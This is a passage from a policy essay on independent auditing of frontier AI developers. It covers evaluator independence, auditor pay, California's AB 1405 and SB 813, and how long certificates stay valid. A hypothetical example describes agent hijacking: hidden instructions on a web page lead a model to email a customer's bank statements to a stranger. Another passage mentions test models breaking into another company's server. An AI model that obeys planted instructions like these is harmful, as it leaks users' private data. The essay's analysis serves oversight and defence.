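Neither of METR's engagements would have fully met the first condition, since Anthropic could veto publication and OpenAI could remove information. Equal access would be a large improvement at most companies, but it would not have let the Hugging Face investigators run the main model, because OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Admitting several groups would make it harder for a company to get rid of criticism by ending one contract.

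### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. The company told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

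OpenAI disputed this account, saying that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety work.

It's unclear from the public statements who is right. The two accounts may describe the same conduct, since an employee who tells an evaluator something important could also break a confidentiality rule. A company has good reason to protect its secrets, but an evaluator can't do her job if employees think they might be fired for answering her questions.

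Larkmoor could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before the evaluators arrive, on what staff may tell them. The agreement could let any employee discuss any safety matter with a named evaluator who has signed a confidentiality contract, and list the few exceptions, such as customers' personal data. Larkmoor would also have to promise not to punish anyone for using this permission. METR's 2025 review used private interviews on a similar principle, though on a much smaller scale.

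### More than a yearly visit

An embedded evaluator could have objected on 3 June, the day Larkmoor's product manager used the emergency route to launch a model. The yearly auditor could only record the lapse after customers had been using the model for months.

The evaluator can also examine evidence before it disappears. Suppose Larkmoor deletes its detailed logs after 90 days and its incidents are spread evenly over the year. An auditor who visits at the end of December will find detailed logs for about a quarter of the year's incidents. An evaluator who is there all year can examine each incident while its logs exist and the engineers still remember it.

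She may also notice work that never leads to a launch. OpenAI describes the model that drove the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. An auditor who checked only the company's public releases would not have examined it.

But working so closely with a company can make the evaluator less independent. She hears the engineers' reasons for a decision before she has formed her own view. They may become her friends, and she may want to work at Larkmoor next. An accountant can leave after writing a harsh report, but the evaluator still needs the same people's help the next week. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

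Even an honest evaluator may leave the public with a misleading record. If she privately warns Larkmoor about twelve faults and it repairs them all, she has advised it well. But if she publishes nothing about them, outsiders may think Larkmoor had no faults. She could keep a dated list of her warnings, publish the number every quarter, and describe any that the company has not dealt with after 30 days. She should also have the right to announce that she has left and why, so that Larkmoor can't quietly end the arrangement if it becomes inconvenient.

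Replacing the evaluators regularly would limit the effect of friendships, but a newcomer may need months to learn how the company works. With a team of three, Larkmoor's outside assessor could replace one person each year, so that nobody stays longer than three years and two people always know the company already.

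## Who pays, and whether one organisation can both advise and audit

Replacing evaluators every few years limits the effect of friendships, but it doesn't change who pays them or who gives them access. An assessor who needs Larkmoor's money or access has a reason to keep the company happy. A different problem, which accountants call self-review, arises when an assessor has to judge safeguards she helped Larkmoor build.

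Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose the technical adviser who suggested Larkmoor's conversation filter also built it, then returned a year later to audit it without pay. She would still be reluctant to report that the filter fails, and she might miss the same weakness she missed while designing it. An accountant who has never advised Larkmoor doesn't have this conflict, but she may hesitate to qualify her opinion if Larkmoor provides half of her firm's income. Paying them both from a public fund would help with the accountant's conflict but not the adviser's.

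Unpaid auditors still need access from developers. METR's unpaid investigators at OpenAI worried that a harsh report might discourage future invitations. Brundage and colleagues write that developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily, so an assessor who wants to see the next model has to stay on good terms with the company. Some groups depend less on these relationships. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Redwood Research calls losing its official relationships with developers "a bummer" but not a threat to its existence.

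### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a different audit system and left the others under the existing one.

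Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, even though Gujarat already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors for false reports.

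The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 per cent of the readings again.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

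The engineers also took measurements at some plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, most of them only just, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance, and the new system reduced this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

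About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. For scale, one standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere.

J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent for air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But the researchers found no clear change in air pollution. The average reduction also depended partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when they capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

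The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since honest reports were most likely to bring severe penalties for those plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit.

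Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. A better-paid auditor can still invent readings if nobody checks them. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. And a randomly assigned auditor will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

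Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee.

### From factories to frontier developers

Some of the Gujarat system would transfer easily, such as having a second tester check the first one's work. Suppose an assigned tester sends Larkmoor's model 2,000 disguised weapons requests and reports eight harmful answers, a rate of 0.4 per cent. A second tester then draws 400 fresh requests from the same collection, sends them to the same version of the model, and finds six harmful answers. If the true rate were 0.4 per cent, six or more would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so somebody should find out why the results differ. The second tester could also check a few of Larkmoor's release dates against the server logs.

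Judgements are much harder to check this way. Two experts can disagree honestly about whether Larkmoor's safeguards are adequate, and a bonus for agreeing with the second expert would reward the first for guessing her opinion. Pressure from the company may also lead an assessor to leave things out or soften her criticism, and repeating her measurements would not reveal this.

Gujarat also had far more auditors to choose from than frontier AI does. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked on the plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. If only two organisations can do a particular audit and one has advised the company, the auditor can't be chosen at random.

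An AI company also takes longer to understand than a dye factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when learning about a client requires a large investment. They think reputation restrains auditors better when a few large firms dominate the market, but they concluded from recent American history that it isn't enough without oversight.

A study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia suggests that skilled analysts feel similar pressure. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but credit ratings resemble AI assessments more closely than soot measurements do.

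The effect on safety would also depend on penalties. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue has less to fear from Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million than a small textile plant has from losing its electricity. Even an honest audit might do little more than embarrass the developer.

### Enron, and the separation of auditing from consulting

In most professions, the client still pays the auditor, but rules restrict what else the auditor may sell. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and losses, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

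The Act bars the auditor of a public company from keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit. An auditor may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves in advance. The committee, not the executives, hires and oversees the auditor. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to someone else after five years. An audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

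Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that the board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

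Certifiers of management systems follow stricter rules on advice. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for these certifiers, a certifier may not help clients set up or run the kind of system it certifies. A person who has advised a client must normally wait two years before taking part in its certification. During an audit, the auditor may explain a fault but must not suggest its cause or a solution. If the auditor found that nobody at Larkmoor was reviewing the risk register, she could report that, but she couldn't tell Larkmoor to give the job to the head of safety.

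### Research on consulting fees

Economists and accountants have studied whether consulting work weakens audits, and the results are mixed. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson compared companies' payments to their auditors with signs that managers had manipulated the accounts. Companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors showed more of these signs, such as meeting or narrowly beating analysts' profit forecasts.

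DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam instead studied companies in financial trouble. An auditor is supposed to warn investors when such a company may not survive, which the company usually does not want. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), they found no significant link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to give this warning. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) then showed that the earlier finding about manipulated accounts depended on how the researchers measured manipulation and fees.

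In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz came closest to testing self-review by separating the kinds of consulting. They studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. Fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, two services that Sarbanes-Oxley had banned, were not significantly linked to more corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Fees for unspecified other services had some association with more corrections.

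These null results don't show that consulting is harmless. Companies chose how much advice to buy, so a well-run company might buy more advice and also keep better accounts, which would hide any damage. Corrections also reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. Still, the research gives little support to the idea that any advice ruins an audit. Lawsuits, professional discipline and valuable reputations also restrained financial auditors. AI assessors have much less of this, so the null results give only limited reassurance about them.

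### AB 1405's independence rules

California lets a company pay its own AI auditor, as in financial auditing. AB 1405, the law that will require AI auditors to register, bars an auditor from a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. Larkmoor may therefore choose its auditor, pay her and replace her the next year.

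The law is stricter about self-review. An auditor may not evaluate a system, process, control or assessment that she "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company, so the adviser who built Larkmoor's filter could not audit it. Her employer apparently could not avoid the rule by sending a colleague, because the definition of an auditor includes companies. The rule has no time limit, so she would be barred from any audit that covered her filter, no matter how long ago she built it. She could audit something unrelated the day after building the filter if she had no other conflict.

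The 12-month rule applies to people who move from the company to the auditor. Someone who left Larkmoor's safety team in March, after helping to run its weapons tests, can't audit those tests until the following March. For moves in the other direction, the law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in its audit. An auditor could finish on Friday, start job talks with Larkmoor on Monday and join it the next week. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have made the auditor wait 12 months after the audit. The enacted law omits this wait, even though the hope of a future job can influence an auditor well before anyone discusses one.

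AB 1405 also bars registered auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations to the authorities. If a junior auditor's boss told her to soften a finding because Larkmoor was an important client, she would have some protection if she reported it.

Under AB 1405, auditors must suggest remedies where appropriate, which certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1 may not do. The suggestions are useful to the company, but they create a mild form of self-review. If the auditor recommends a filter and Larkmoor buys it, she has some reason to conclude the next year that it works. On a plain reading, recommending the filter isn't materially designing it, so she could audit Larkmoor again, though her position would be much worse if she had written the code.

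### The case for doing both

The main argument for letting one organisation advise and audit is that few people can do either job well. The people who know most about biological misuse, for example, are likely to be the ones a regulator would want as auditors. Suppose six organisations are competent to assess biological safeguards, and Larkmoor hires four of them to improve its own. If any past advice disqualifies an assessor, the auditor must be one of the other two. If Larkmoor hired all six, no competent organisation could audit it.

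An assessor who helps a developer also learns things she would struggle to learn from documents. Someone who has spent three months attacking Larkmoor's filters knows which attacks nearly worked and which engineers will answer candidly. A new auditor might spend most of her budget finding this out. Kim and colleagues go further and make concrete recommendations one of five requirements for a good assessment, because they see little use in a diagnosis that leaves the team not knowing what to do next.

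These are good arguments for letting auditors report faults and explain how to fix them, but weaker ones for letting them build the fix. A red-teamer who reports that a filter misses ciphers wants the next auditor to confirm her finding, but if she then builds the new filter, she wants that auditor to find nothing. She can still share much of what she knows by giving the auditor her notes and test cases, as long as someone else runs the tests and decides whether the filter passes.

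### Legal duties and minimal compliance

Strictly separating audits from advice makes an auditor more like an inspector, and people tell inspectors less. The Center for Democracy and Technology raises a similar concern about legal duties. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal reviews. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center fears that a legal duty encourages minimal compliance and deprives assessors of the support they need for deeper changes.

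Suppose Larkmoor pays product managers a bonus for launching on time, which tempts them to use the emergency route around the release gate. Under the Center's guidelines, audits should examine such incentives. But if the law requires only a signed evaluation before each release, Larkmoor's lawyers may tell the managers to answer only questions about signatures. The auditor can then finish her work without hearing about the bonus. An adviser whom the managers trusted might have persuaded the company to change it.

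Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both of California's auditor laws, worries more about what companies will do if the law doesn't require audits. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models to reassure the public without sincerely trying to find problems, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. When an assessment is voluntary, a company can choose an easy test, stop when the results look bad, and publish only the favourable part, all of which a law can prohibit.

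The Gujarat trial gives some support to Bauer-Kahan's view. Plants in both groups had the same legal duty to submit an audit. Under the old system, they could meet it with a cheap report containing invented numbers. The new system made honest reporting easier for auditors than false reporting, and the worst polluters cut their pollution. Under New York's hiring law, the duty was so weak that employers could post an audit with data on hardly any of their own applicants and carry on as before.

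But the trial measured pollution rather than candour. A plant manager can't easily hide soot from an engineer with the right equipment, while a Larkmoor engineer can keep quiet about a weakness that no outsider has thought to test. The Center's argument is strongest for problems of this kind, but it is a judgement from policy work and doesn't show that developers confide more in assessors when no law applies.

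Using separate organisations could partly address both concerns. Larkmoor's engineers could talk to an adviser in confidence while an auditor checked whether the company met its legal duties. The company would then be tempted to report problems only to the adviser, to keep them from the auditor. To prevent this, Larkmoor could keep the adviser's interview notes confidential but give the auditor every test log, every confirmed fault and the date of each repair. This would let engineers speculate freely about what might be wrong without allowing the company to hide what it had found.

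### Other ways to pay, choose and check auditors

Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropists and AI companies currently provide most of the money for outside assessment. Insurers, regulators, large business customers or an industry levy could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies on how well they work.

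Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money for audits. She compares AI companies paying auditors directly to bond sellers shopping for the ratings they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment. A levy would cost developers very little. If the companies covered had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $10 million a year. That would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits, which Brundage and colleagues roughly price at $1 million or more each.

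The paper's argument for insurers is that an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents alongside its certificate. The argument is still reasonable for ordinary losses, but it fails for the largest ones. If Larkmoor's policy pays at most $50 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to pay for an expensive search for catastrophic faults.

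Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The table compares this with the other remedies.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The auditor's income no longer comes from the company she criticises | The company may still choose the auditor; self-review | A levy, and a body to set fees |
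| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Self-review, unless the regulator excludes past advisers | Time for newcomers to learn; a larger pool of auditors |
| Random re-checks | Invented or careless measurements | Poor judgement and omitted findings | A second tester and a preserved copy of the model |
| Overseer of auditors | Repeated bad work by the same auditor | Pressure that leaves no trace in the files | Experts who could otherwise be auditing |
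| Separate teams in one firm | People judging their own work | The firm earns money from both teams | Little, apart from some lost knowledge |
| Separate organisations | Self-review, and pressure from consulting income | Pressure from the audit fee and the need for access | Two groups learning the same system |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the auditor is too lenient | Harm above the policy limit or outside the policy | Higher premiums |

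Using separate teams to advise and audit is the cheapest remedy for the conflict of interest, and probably the weakest. If a firm earns $5 million from advising Larkmoor and $1 million from auditing it, its partners will care more about the advisory income, even if the teams are separate.

A pooled fund does more, but it should not be the only safeguard. If Larkmoor can still pick its auditor, a lenient one will get more work from the fund than a strict one. A regulator could instead list the qualified organisations, remove any that had built part of what the audit covered, and choose one of the rest at random for a three-year term. This would be similar to the Gujarat system, but with a longer term because auditors need time to learn how an AI company works.

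An auditor assigned by the state and paid from a pooled fund would still need a right of access. Illinois law gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need, but it does not create a pooled fund or have the state assign auditors. An evaluator testing an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement has even less protection, because the developer can decline to renew the agreement. Guaranteed access to the next model may matter more to that evaluator than a change in who pays her.

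## How long a result holds and who can rely on it

Even an independent auditor with full access can only describe the system as it was when she examined it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and software, and customers keep changing how they use them.

An audit's findings about the past don't expire. If Larkmoor finished eleven of its twelve evaluations on time in 2028, that will still be true in 2035. But readers usually want to know whether the product they are about to use behaves like the one the auditor examined, and every change to the product makes the audit report a weaker guide to that.

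### The same model with a new tool

In March a tester sends version 4 of Larkmoor's chat model 3,000 requests drawn at random from a collection of weapons questions and finds no harmful answers. He certifies with 95 per cent confidence that the model gives a harmful answer to at most one in 1,000 such requests. The model can only write text at this point.

In May, Larkmoor lets the model read web pages and send emails. The engineers don't change the weights, so the model's digital fingerprint still matches the one on the certificate. A customer asks it to compare savings accounts. One of the pages it reads contains hidden instructions to email her bank statements to a stranger, and the model follows them. This is agent hijacking, the kind of attack that CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent.

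A second tester repeats the March test and again finds no harmful answers. She then gives the model 250 browsing tasks with instructions planted in the pages, and it follows them in 20 cases, or 8 per cent.

Both testers are right. The certificate covers requests that a user types, while the new attack arrives on a web page. The first tester also looked for harm only in the model's answers, but in the savings example the answer is a good list of accounts and the harm is in the email. The certificate still accurately describes the March product, but Larkmoor no longer sells it.

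Other changes can have the same effect. Larkmoor might rewrite the model's hidden instructions to make it more helpful, or relax a filter because chemistry students complain about it. It might also change how it routes requests between models. Suppose version 4 fails on 0.05 per cent of requests, and Larkmoor starts sending a fifth of them to a smaller model that fails on 1 per cent. The overall failure rate becomes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.24 per cent. This is more than twice the certified limit, although version 4 is as safe as before.

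A result can also go out of date even if Larkmoor changes nothing. In the earlier example, the model gave harmful answers to 0.4 per cent of plain weapons requests and 1.5 per cent of disguised ones. If one request in ten is disguised, the overall rate is 0.51 per cent. If people then learn how to disguise requests from a popular video, and half of all requests are disguised, the rate rises to 0.95 per cent. A newly discovered jailbreak could quickly raise it much further.

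### Conditions, reviews and monitoring

The simplest remedy is to write the conditions on the certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, the safety configuration, how customers access the system, and the changes that require a new evaluation. Larkmoor's certificate could include a condition that it lapses if the model gains any tool that can send information outside the conversation. A customer who knew about the email feature could then see that the certificate no longer applied.

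Deciding which smaller changes matter is harder, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus for AI. A numerical threshold would help, but Larkmoor could exceed it gradually. Ten updates might each raise the failure rate by 0.02 percentage points, too little to require a review, and together raise it by 0.2 points, which is twice the certified limit. The tester should therefore compare each update with the version he certified, not with the previous update.

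A second remedy is a review triggered by an event, such as a new release, more training or a serious incident. It need not repeat the whole audit. When Larkmoor adds email, the auditor can test for hijacking without rechecking the executive's signatures. But she has to learn about the change in time, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors in advance. They also warn auditors not to overreact. If every small update suspended Larkmoor's certificate, it would be suspended most of the year and customers would learn to ignore it.

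The third remedy is continuous monitoring, in which software keeps testing the product and checking its settings. Suppose the monitor sends 300 new weapons requests a day and raises an alarm if three or more of that day's answers are harmful. At a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, this would cause about one false alarm a year. If a faulty update raised the rate to 1 per cent, the monitor would have a 58 per cent chance of raising the alarm on the first day and about 92 per cent within three days.

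That monitor would have missed the email problem, because the typed requests would have stayed clean. Larkmoor also needs software that compares the current tools, filters, routing and hidden instructions with those on the certificate and sends an alert when they differ. The alerts should go directly from the servers to the auditor, because otherwise Larkmoor decides which changes she hears about.

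Somebody must also tell the people relying on a certificate when the tester withdraws it. Otherwise, a bank that saved a copy in March would not know that the tester withdrew it in May. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", which would automatically flag or downgrade a certificate after a material change until someone reviews it. They also suggest that an oversight body run a public website showing each company's recent audit conclusions. Information security and aviation already have versions of live certification, but companies update AI systems far more often than aircraft.

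### A yearly audit of a monthly product

An audit of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, or the two Astra models that AISI had reported on by December.

If Larkmoor replaces its model every month, a yearly test describes the current model for at most one month a year. If testing and writing the report take more than a month, Larkmoor will have replaced the tested model before the report appears. Larkmoor could pay for a new AAL-1 audit, the least thorough kind, after every release, but auditors would then be there almost all the time. Twelve audits a year would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate.

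Brundage and colleagues would instead time each check by how quickly its subject changes. An auditor could examine Larkmoor's governance, release gate and security once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and leave the product's settings and daily behaviour to automated monitoring. Under this plan, the annual Illinois audit is frequent enough to check whether Larkmoor generally follows its procedures, but too infrequent for a customer to rely on it to judge whether today's model is safe.

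Some proposals call for more frequent checks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year for ongoing verification. Even with the quarterly tests for an AIUC-1 certificate, Larkmoor would have time to release three models between one test and the next.

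### What SB 813 does in a lawsuit

Suppose the stranger uses the bank statements to steal the customer's savings, and the customer sues Larkmoor in California. Larkmoor cites an audit it passed in March.

Under the enacted text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit claiming that the development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. A business that only uses Larkmoor's model could therefore also benefit from an audit. The audit must have followed "a standard identified under this chapter". The criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) are not due until May 2027, so an audit done before the state identifies any standards may not count.

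The clause doesn't mention IVOs, and hiring one doesn't guarantee that the clause applies. If an IVO only attacked Larkmoor's model and counted the successful attacks, its work might not be an "audit" in the law's sense, even if its method was excellent.

According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of the clause is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the customer, because the law refers to performing an audit, not passing one. If the auditor had warned that nobody had tested the email tool, the customer would want the court to read the report and Larkmoor would not.

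SB 813 does not give Larkmoor immunity, limit the damages or require the court to presume that the company was careful. Under the law, publishing criteria does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. The law does protect companies in one way, since failing to meet a standard under it does not by itself make them liable. The customer would still have to show that Larkmoor did something wrong under ordinary law.

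### Whether a passed audit shows reasonable care

In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The court would therefore ask what a careful developer would have done before giving the model access to email.

If the March audit checked only the dates on evaluation reports, it provides almost no evidence about this. If it covered how Larkmoor approves new tools, and Larkmoor followed that procedure in May, it is much better evidence. The evidence would be stronger still if Larkmoor had also tested the tool against hijacking and fixed the problems it found. But even a thorough audit can't excuse Larkmoor for ignoring something it learned afterwards, for example if an engineer reported the hijacking problem in April and a manager launched the tool anyway.

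The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of an early draft of SB 813, quotes the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the bill. The group argued that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, and that a company can already argue that following them fulfilled its duty of care. If so, the enacted clause mostly confirms what judges could already do, though it may make an audit harder to exclude from evidence.

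### Suing the auditor

The customer may also want to sue the auditor, especially if Larkmoor has gone bankrupt. SB 813 neither makes auditors liable to injured people nor protects auditors from their lawsuits, so she would have to rely on general law.

The customer who lost her savings has no contract with the auditor, which limits her ability to sue in California. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a financial audit case, the state's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to the client. Other people can sue over a careless false statement in the report if the auditor meant them to rely on it in a particular kind of transaction. A bank might be able to sue if the auditor knew it would use the report to decide whether to buy Larkmoor's model. The customer, who had never heard of the auditor, probably couldn't.

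Physical injuries may be treated differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes bring a claim against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. But she said she had relied on the seal, whereas someone hurt by a weapon that a stranger built with Larkmoor's help would not have relied on any such assurance. European courts disagreed for years about the certifier's liability in the PIP breast implant case, and it is at least as hard to predict how an American court would treat an AI auditor.

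A regulator can punish a bad auditor without compensating anyone. If an auditor breaks AB 1405's rules, California can remove her from the registry and refer her to the Attorney General. Four technology industry groups, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that auditors should also face legal consequences for negligence and that courts should be able to rely on audit reports.

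Auditors are small compared with the damages they could owe. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 for examining Larkmoor's most dangerous model and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of having to pay $50 million. Her expected loss is $1 million, twice her fee, so she should turn the job down. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse for this reason to examine the riskiest systems, which most need outside assessment.

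### Protecting people who test in good faith

Larkmoor might also sue an auditor whose honest report caused its share price to fall. Outside researchers without a contract face a further risk because good testing can look like misuse. A researcher who sends Larkmoor's model hundreds of disguised weapons requests may lose her account or receive a lawyer's letter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, which would protect testers from legal claims only if they acted in good faith under published rules, reported flaws responsibly and did not misuse confidential information. It would also stop companies from suspending testers' accounts for legitimate tests. Testers might have to show afterwards that they had met the conditions.

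Larkmoor could offer much of this protection now by publishing what outsiders may test, giving them somewhere to report faults, and promising not to retaliate. However, it can only permit attacks on its own systems. If a test goes wrong and the model breaks into another company's server, as happened in several tests in 2026, Larkmoor's promise doesn't bind that company.

A safe harbour for auditors also has to leave somebody responsible. If a law protected Larkmoor because it had passed an audit and protected the auditor because she had followed good practice, the customer might not be able to recover her savings from either. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap and want any safe harbour to avoid it.

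### Why a private report gives outsiders little

An adviser who helps Larkmoor secure its email tool normally writes for Larkmoor alone. A bank that obtained her report would struggle to show that she had meant the bank to rely on it. The bank also might not know that Larkmoor had asked her to ignore the browser.

The bank could ask the adviser to agree in writing that it may rely on her report. She would probably want a higher fee and a wider scope, and the work would then start to resemble an audit. If Larkmoor instead advertises that "experts have secured our agent", the bank is relying on Larkmoor's statement and would have to complain to Larkmoor if the statement were false.

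After an accident, the customer's lawyers may be able to obtain a private report in the lawsuit and use it to show what Larkmoor knew. This is fair to the customer, but it gives Larkmoor a reason to ask for vague reports, or to hire advisers through its lawyers to try to keep the findings confidential.

### Legal protection in exchange for an audit

SB 813 originally offered companies much more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2025 draft would have given a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if a state-designated private body had certified the AI system. The defence would have excluded only intentional misconduct, and would have covered both the system's developer and businesses that used it.

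The best reason for such a bargain is that it gives companies a strong incentive to accept outside scrutiny that the law doesn't otherwise require. A developer that met demanding standards would also know its legal position, instead of waiting years for a jury to decide what it should have done. Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency, and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt AI.

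The Committee objected that protected companies would lose their reason to do more than the certificate required. Suppose a repair to Larkmoor's email tool would cost $5 million and prevent an expected $15 million in harm. If Larkmoor has to pay for the harm, it saves $10 million by making the repair. If a certificate protects it from having to pay and doesn't require the repair, Larkmoor saves $5 million by doing nothing, and its customers bear the loss.

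Certifiers would also have competed for clients who wanted protection, which could have rewarded the most lenient certifiers. Businesses would have had a reason not to look for faults. In the Committee's example, a company notices serious problems with certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family can't hold the company or the developer liable.

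The bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. An injured person could rebut the presumption with evidence. This is fairer, but much of that evidence would be in the developer's own files.

Both versions depended on the system being certified "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries", so whether a certificate had expired could have decided a case. If Larkmoor's March certificate had remained formally valid after the company added an email tool, it might have protected Larkmoor from a claim about that tool, even though nobody had tested it. The draft required certifiers to specify how long their certificates lasted and which updates needed a new one, but left the details to them.

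The enacted clause suits today's audits better. BSA, a software industry group that opposed SB 813, thought even the later bill was premature and did too little to ensure that IVOs are competent. If BSA is right, that is another reason not to let an IVO's approval decide a lawsuit. Stronger protection might become reasonable once auditors can judge whether safeguards are adequate, but it should cover only the risks and configuration they tested, and a company that ignores a known fault should lose it.

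The table compares five documents that Larkmoor might hold. The last column assumes that no contract or law gives readers additional rights.

| Output | Exact claim | Main assumption | What ends it | Who may rely on it | Recourse if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance opinion | Larkmoor substantially complied with Section 10 of the Illinois Act in 2028, apart from the stated deviations | The records are genuine and the list of releases is complete | Nothing, for 2028; changes to the framework, staff or release gate make it a weaker guide to later years | Larkmoor's board and the state; the public, as far as the redacted report allows | The Attorney General can sue Larkmoor for violations; outsiders' claims against the auditor are uncertain |
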